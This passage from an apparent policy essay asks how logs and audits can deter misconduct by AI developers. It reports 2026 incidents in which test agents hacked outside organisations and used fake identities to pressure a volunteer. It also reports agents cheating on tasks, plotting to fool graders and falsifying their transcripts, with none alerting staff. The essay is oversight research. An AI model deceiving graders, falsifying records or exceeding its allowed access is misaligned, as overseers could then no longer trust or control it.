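OpenAI therefore had records, and people were looking at some of them. The weak factor in the deterrence formula was d, the chance that a reviewer recognises a breach. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an intruder had taken them, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies established the connection by comparing their records, as a tax office checks a return against the employer's figures.

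OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own stored test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff found six runs, out of 141,006, in which models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it on. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

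Random spot checks would probably not have worked. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the six runs, reviewers would have had to read about 32% of the total, or 45,000 transcripts:

1 − (1 − 0.32)⁶ ≈ 0.90

Anthropic found all three incidents by the day after it began searching. People knew by then what to look for, and they presumably used software to find it.

At AISI, security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped the tests within an hour. They then reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and it admits that nobody had set up live monitoring.

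The transcripts were very useful for reconstructing what had happened, but the first alarm did not come from them or from the agents in any of these cases. Of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that used the message board, investigators found only a handful that considered alerting staff and none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A developer can't assume that a large group of agents will include a whistleblower, as a large workforce might.

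### How regulators responded

In October, the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could start that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But the AI Act exempts research, and these incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.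 Legal experts doubt that the law covers this.

The Commission also had to rely heavily on what the companies chose to disclose. Hugging Face had noticed the intruder in its systems itself, but the public might never have heard of Anthropic's three incidents if Anthropic had not searched its transcripts and disclosed what it found.

### What outside evaluators get to see

A company's logs can be used to check the company as well as its software, but only if someone outside the company can read them. Most of the recent experience with this kind of access comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

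After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company for data. Air-crash investigators do not normally have to negotiate such limits with the airline.

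OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, then a broader set that brought the total to about 1,300. To see how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. They could check this because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

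The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made mistakes that the humans did not catch for some time. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have detected them. Software can therefore solve much of the volume problem, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer recognises what matters.

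METR later worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

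METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the report's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

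The access still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

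Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since rivals could copy methods that speed up research. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies publish hashes and short summaries of secret records. A regulator who later sees a record in confidence could confirm that nobody has changed it. The public would still have to trust whoever had seen the full version.

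METR took no payment from either company, so it avoids the worst problem of the Gujarat auditors, who depended for their fees on the factories they inspected. But it still depends on companies for access. In its report on OpenAI, METR says it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

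### Can a log deter an AI agent?

The threat of dismissal or a fine works on people because they have something to lose. An AI agent may not, but a developer can change a model's behaviour by training it. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another AI model, scores each attempt at a task, and training makes the kind of behaviour that earned high scores more likely. If the grader misses a breach, training can reinforce it.

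OpenAI found examples of cheating when it reviewed its training of the main model in the Hugging Face incident. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program, but it copied the original instead and received a reward. Cheating of this kind became more common as training went on.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether such training teaches a model to please its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. The later versions sided with the grader more often. The evidence comes from only one run of one model, but it is better than a comparison of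 different models, which would also differ in their data and design.

A developer that uses logs to grade an agent may therefore teach it to produce logs that get good grades. This went badly wrong in the Hugging Face incident. METR found that the agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, without doing the hacking that the tasks required. As far as METR knows, the agents could have submitted these answers and passed. But they wrote in their reasoning that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating.

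The expected review discouraged the simplest form of cheating, but many of the agents looked for ways to fool the grader or falsify their transcripts instead of doing the tasks honestly. (Many of the tasks were impossible, although OpenAI had not intended this.) METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the tasks. If METR is right, this would be an extreme case of displacement, in which expecting a check that did not exist helped turn cheating on a test into a break-in at another company.

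About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. An investigator therefore needs records that the agent can't access.

A reviewer can also stop an agent without deterring it. In preliminary tests, OpenAI ran some of the transcripts through its own system for checking an agent's riskier actions before they take effect, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

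The agents did not try to hide their reasoning and often described their deceptions openly in it. METR is unsure why, but suggests one possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning. If that is correct, a developer that starts penalizing bad intentions in the reasoning could lose the record where agents state them most openly.

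## What does the evidence imply for the design and testing of AI record-keeping?

None of the trials in villages, hospitals and restaurants involved an AI developer, so their numbers don't carry over directly. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that when a trial of medical AI finds better diagnoses, it supports only the combination of model, doctors and working routine tested. The 41% fall in leakage in Andhra Pradesh came from smartcards and village paymasters, so it is not an estimate of how much a compute log would cut false reporting.

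The steps by which a record changes behaviour are safer to carry over to AI. A log can't deter a village official or an AI company if it leaves out the relevant conduct, if nobody reads it, or if nothing happens when somebody does.

### How AI developers differ from village officials

Only a few companies train the most capable models, whereas the welfare trials involved thousands of officials. A regulator could afford to keep staff at each company, which should make breaches easier to find. Punishing breaches may be harder, because rich companies can pay for lawyers, lobbyists and ways around the rules. In the Philippines, evasion shifted most where importers had the most to gain. District officials in Bihar, who had far less money than an AI company, got an anti-theft reform cancelled within seven months.

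The worst harms from AI may also be rare and irreversible. A state can recover from theft, so cutting it by 41% is a success, but cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 41% would leave most of the danger. Fines are a weaker deterrent to such harms, because no company can pay for damage that exceeds its own value. Records are therefore less effective as a basis for later punishment. They can still prevent harm if smaller breaches come first and someone is required to act on them. Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

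Records are also less effective when the rules are unclear, because breaches are then hard to prove, as they were in Brazil's health services. The EU's AI Act does not define adequate risk mitigation, which gives companies power and makes them harder to supervise, according to *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026). Until the rules are clearer, logs will be most useful for establishing facts that are hard to dispute, such as whether a company ran a promised test before release.

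Finally, regulators depend on developers for knowledge, because most expertise in the safety of the leading models is inside the companies that build them (Fortune, 2026). More records could increase this dependence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A small agency that receives a million transcripts may have to ask the developer which ones matter. Outside experts can reduce this dependence. In May 2026, for example, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

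Overall, these differences weaken punishment after the event more than they weaken checks before a decision, so AI record-keeping should rely mainly on such checks.

### A reader and a deadline for every log

A company that keeps a log should name the person who must read it and set a deadline for finishing. In several trials, recording achieved little until someone followed up, though at the American hospital the follow-up was only a warning email. Ojewale and colleagues already propose that the audit trail record the owner of each AI system, so recording a reviewer as well would be a small addition. When a release depends on a safety test, the deadline for reading the test's log should fall before the release.

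But a named reviewer can sign without reading, and the volume of AI-written work makes this tempting. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also found that human reviewers' comments per line of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026 in the open-source AI projects they studied. This may be because cleaner code needs fewer comments, but reviewers may also be skimming.

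Bodkin and colleagues propose questioning researchers as well as checking their records. An outside auditor would pick a piece of research and study it without telling the team, then call them in at short notice and question them for about ninety minutes. The team could use AI to find and display its work, but not to answer questions. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. No AI company has tried this yet.

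### Who pays and chooses the checkers

Companies should not choose or pay the people who check their records. In Gujarat, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a polluting plant when they were assigned at random and paid centrally, and their work was re-checked.

Current practice in AI falls short of this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the consulting firm Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has also given METR "employee-like access", according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish its results.

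OpenAI has agreed to pilots with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The nonprofit Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides what they may see and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months, negotiated a similar right to explain the limits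 of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that audits the auditors. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would pay assessors from a pooled fund, with set criteria for who qualifies.

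Money is not the only tie between evaluators and AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many evaluation groups share staff, board members and donors, and have close ties to the industry. The head of one such group, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A pooled fund would not remove these ties, but banning anyone who had worked for an AI company would exclude many of the people able to understand the records. Re-checks by a second team are a better safeguard, and they also catch honest mistakes.

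The second team should not rely on the same AI model as the system it is checking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor is likely to share that system's blind spots if both run on one model. Suppose the system and the auditor each miss 10% of faults. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

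That is 1% if their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0) but 5.5% if ρ = 0.5.

### What random checks can find

Some checks should be random, because a higher risk of random audits reduced corrupt purchasing in Brazil. Suppose that 1% of the entries in a large log are false, and that a checker always recognises a false entry. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of a log's entries are false, checking 100 entries at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one false entry, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 checks are enough even for a million entries. If the checker recognises only half of the false entries, the chance for 300 checks falls to 78%.

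Random checks are much less likely to catch rare breaches. If a log of a million entries contains a single false one, which hides a failed safety test, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Random checks can therefore show whether a log is generally accurate, but they are a poor way to find a single serious falsification.

Inspectors who know where to look can also do better than random selection, as Gujarat's pollution inspectors did. A sensible compromise would be to check every entry behind a major release, follow up warning signs, and make some checks at random so that reviewers learn what they are missing. Bodkin and colleagues recommend a similar mix. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) suggests that regulators fully re-test a small random share of audited hiring tools, because auditors currently depend on data from the companies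 they audit.

### Entries that nobody made

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests and leaves the 1,000 with alarming results out of the log. The other 99,000 entries are all true, so the share of false entries is zero. The chance of finding one is then

1 − 1ⁿ = 0

however many entries the checker reads. A hash chain would not help either, because nobody altered or deleted an entry.

To find jobs missing from the developer's log, the checker has to start from a different list. If a cloud provider's records show all 100,000 jobs, the checker can pick jobs at random from those records and look for the matching entries in the log. If one job in a hundred has no entry, 100 random picks have a 63% chance of finding at least one missing entry. Third-party records should therefore take priority over extra checks of the developer's own log. Evidence from Denmark supports this, since taxpayers there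 hid almost none of the income that third parties reported.

The main difficulty is that some leading developers own their data centres, so no outside provider has a list of the computing jobs they run. A regulator would have to compile one from chip purchases, electricity bills and the logs of other companies. Hugging Face's records, for example, helped to trace the 2026 attack.

Even two matching records miss conduct that neither covers, such as the unsafe driving that American truck logs left out. An AI regulator could ask outside testers to look for dangers that a developer's log lists as fixed, or survey staff anonymously about skipped tests. These checks have limits. AI safety has no equivalent of the satellites that exposed China's false pollution readings, staff may lie in surveys, and outsiders can't test a model that never leaves the company. But even a rough measure can show a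 change in conduct if its error stays about the same.

### Decisions and mistakes

An AI company's record should determine whether it gets something it wants, as records did for wage money in Bihar and eventually for grain deliveries in Jharkhand. For example, a company might need a reviewed test log before it could release a model. McKernon and colleagues similarly propose relying first on a ban on using unregistered models, and only second on fines.

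People and AI agents have more reason to falsify a record when more depends on it, and both Jharkhand's ration customers and OpenAI's agents falsified records. A release should therefore depend on entries that someone can check against another source. Regulators should also consider forgiving gaps that predate a new duty, because holding dealers to account for old grain hurt households in Jharkhand.

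Companies and their staff also need a way to correct wrongful flags. Jharkhand cancelled the ration cards of many real households as fake, and a rule that stopped any computing job that looked like unreported AI training could hold up a climate simulation. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions.

Appeals can become a loophole, though, like the "exempt days" that Rajasthan's nurses claimed. A company with a large legal department could contest every flag. Under the plan by Bodkin and colleagues, restrictions stay in force during an appeal, and a separate board decides it. A guilty company then gains nothing by delaying, but an innocent one has to wait, so the board needs a deadline too.

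### How to test oversight with only a few firms

Only four developers took part in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026. If a regulator randomly chose two of them for extra inspections and the inspections had no effect, those two would still behave better than the other two one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two firms from four.

The regulator could instead randomise within firms, across months, data centres or training runs. If it inspected one company in 6 randomly chosen months out of 12, there would be 924 possible schedules, enough to tell a clear effect from luck. Large companies have thousands of employees, so they could repeat the hospital's email experiment with staff who skip a required sign-off.

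A trial that compares inspected months with uninspected ones will understate the effect of inspections if they make people more careful all year, because the same people work in both. The Washington body-camera trial may have understated its effect in the same way. The company should also not know in advance which months the inspector will choose, or it could postpone a risky run.

The trial would also need to measure misconduct independently of the inspections, as engineers did in Indonesia by taking samples from the roads. For AI, researchers without the power to punish could later check a sample of jobs from every month against the log.

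Reviewers' skill is easier to measure. A company could plant 50 false entries in a copy of its log and count how many the reviewers flag. If they flagged 30, their estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The company should also remove some genuine entries from the copy to test whether reviewers notice gaps. It could use the results to estimate d in the deterrence formula, since d is otherwise mostly guesswork. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual.

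Governments can also learn from introducing record-keeping duties in stages, if they choose at random who must comply first. The EU's separate deadlines for hiring tools and for AI in products such as medical devices let researchers compare the two groups, but these differ in so many ways that a random order would be far better.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that it is counterproductive to postpone rules on transparency and accountability because they are not yet "evidence-based". That is a good reason not to wait for trial results before requiring logs. Regulators could still run an experiment by having every developer start keeping logs at once and choosing at random where to carry out the first extra inspections, since they could not inspect everything on the first day.

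Whatever the study design, researchers should publish their outcome measures before they start, so that others can tell if they later switch measures, as happened in many medical trials. With so few AI companies, researchers would be strongly tempted to pick a flattering measure afterwards. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, call for AI research to adopt advance registration, larger samples and publication of negative results.

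### Tests proposed and run in 2025–2026

Randomised trials are common in AI research. They usually measure how access to AI affects people, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines them that way. No published trial seems to have measured how inspections or logs affect AI developers.

Tests with planted problems are closer to what regulators need. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate test results in a controlled copy of a company's research environment, then counting how often the company's oversight catches it. The paper rates the feasibility of this as only low to moderate, and acknowledges that the score would not quite measure oversight in real work. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a smaller test of this kind, but it had only one audit team and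 ten models, too few to estimate a detection rate. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a similar test for human supervisors, who would monitor an AI system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed its errors and stepped in. This would reveal much more than a checklist confirming that supervisors have been trained and have a stop button.

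Bodkin and colleagues propose the most detailed plan, a pilot of their comprehension audits. Two auditors would do 22 audits in about three months, which would give them a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of the work would fail an audit. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' training and access to internal systems. The researchers would choose their measures in advance, including whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time.

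The pilot would show whether such audits are practical, but not whether they change behaviour, because it has no comparison group. To help measure that effect, the company could tell a randomly chosen half of its teams that they might be audited, then audit some teams from each half. If the auditors found no problems, the staff might understand their work well, or the auditors might have missed something. To help distinguish the two, the company could add a few unfamiliar changes to a test copy of a team's code and see whether the auditors discover that nobody on the team can explain them.
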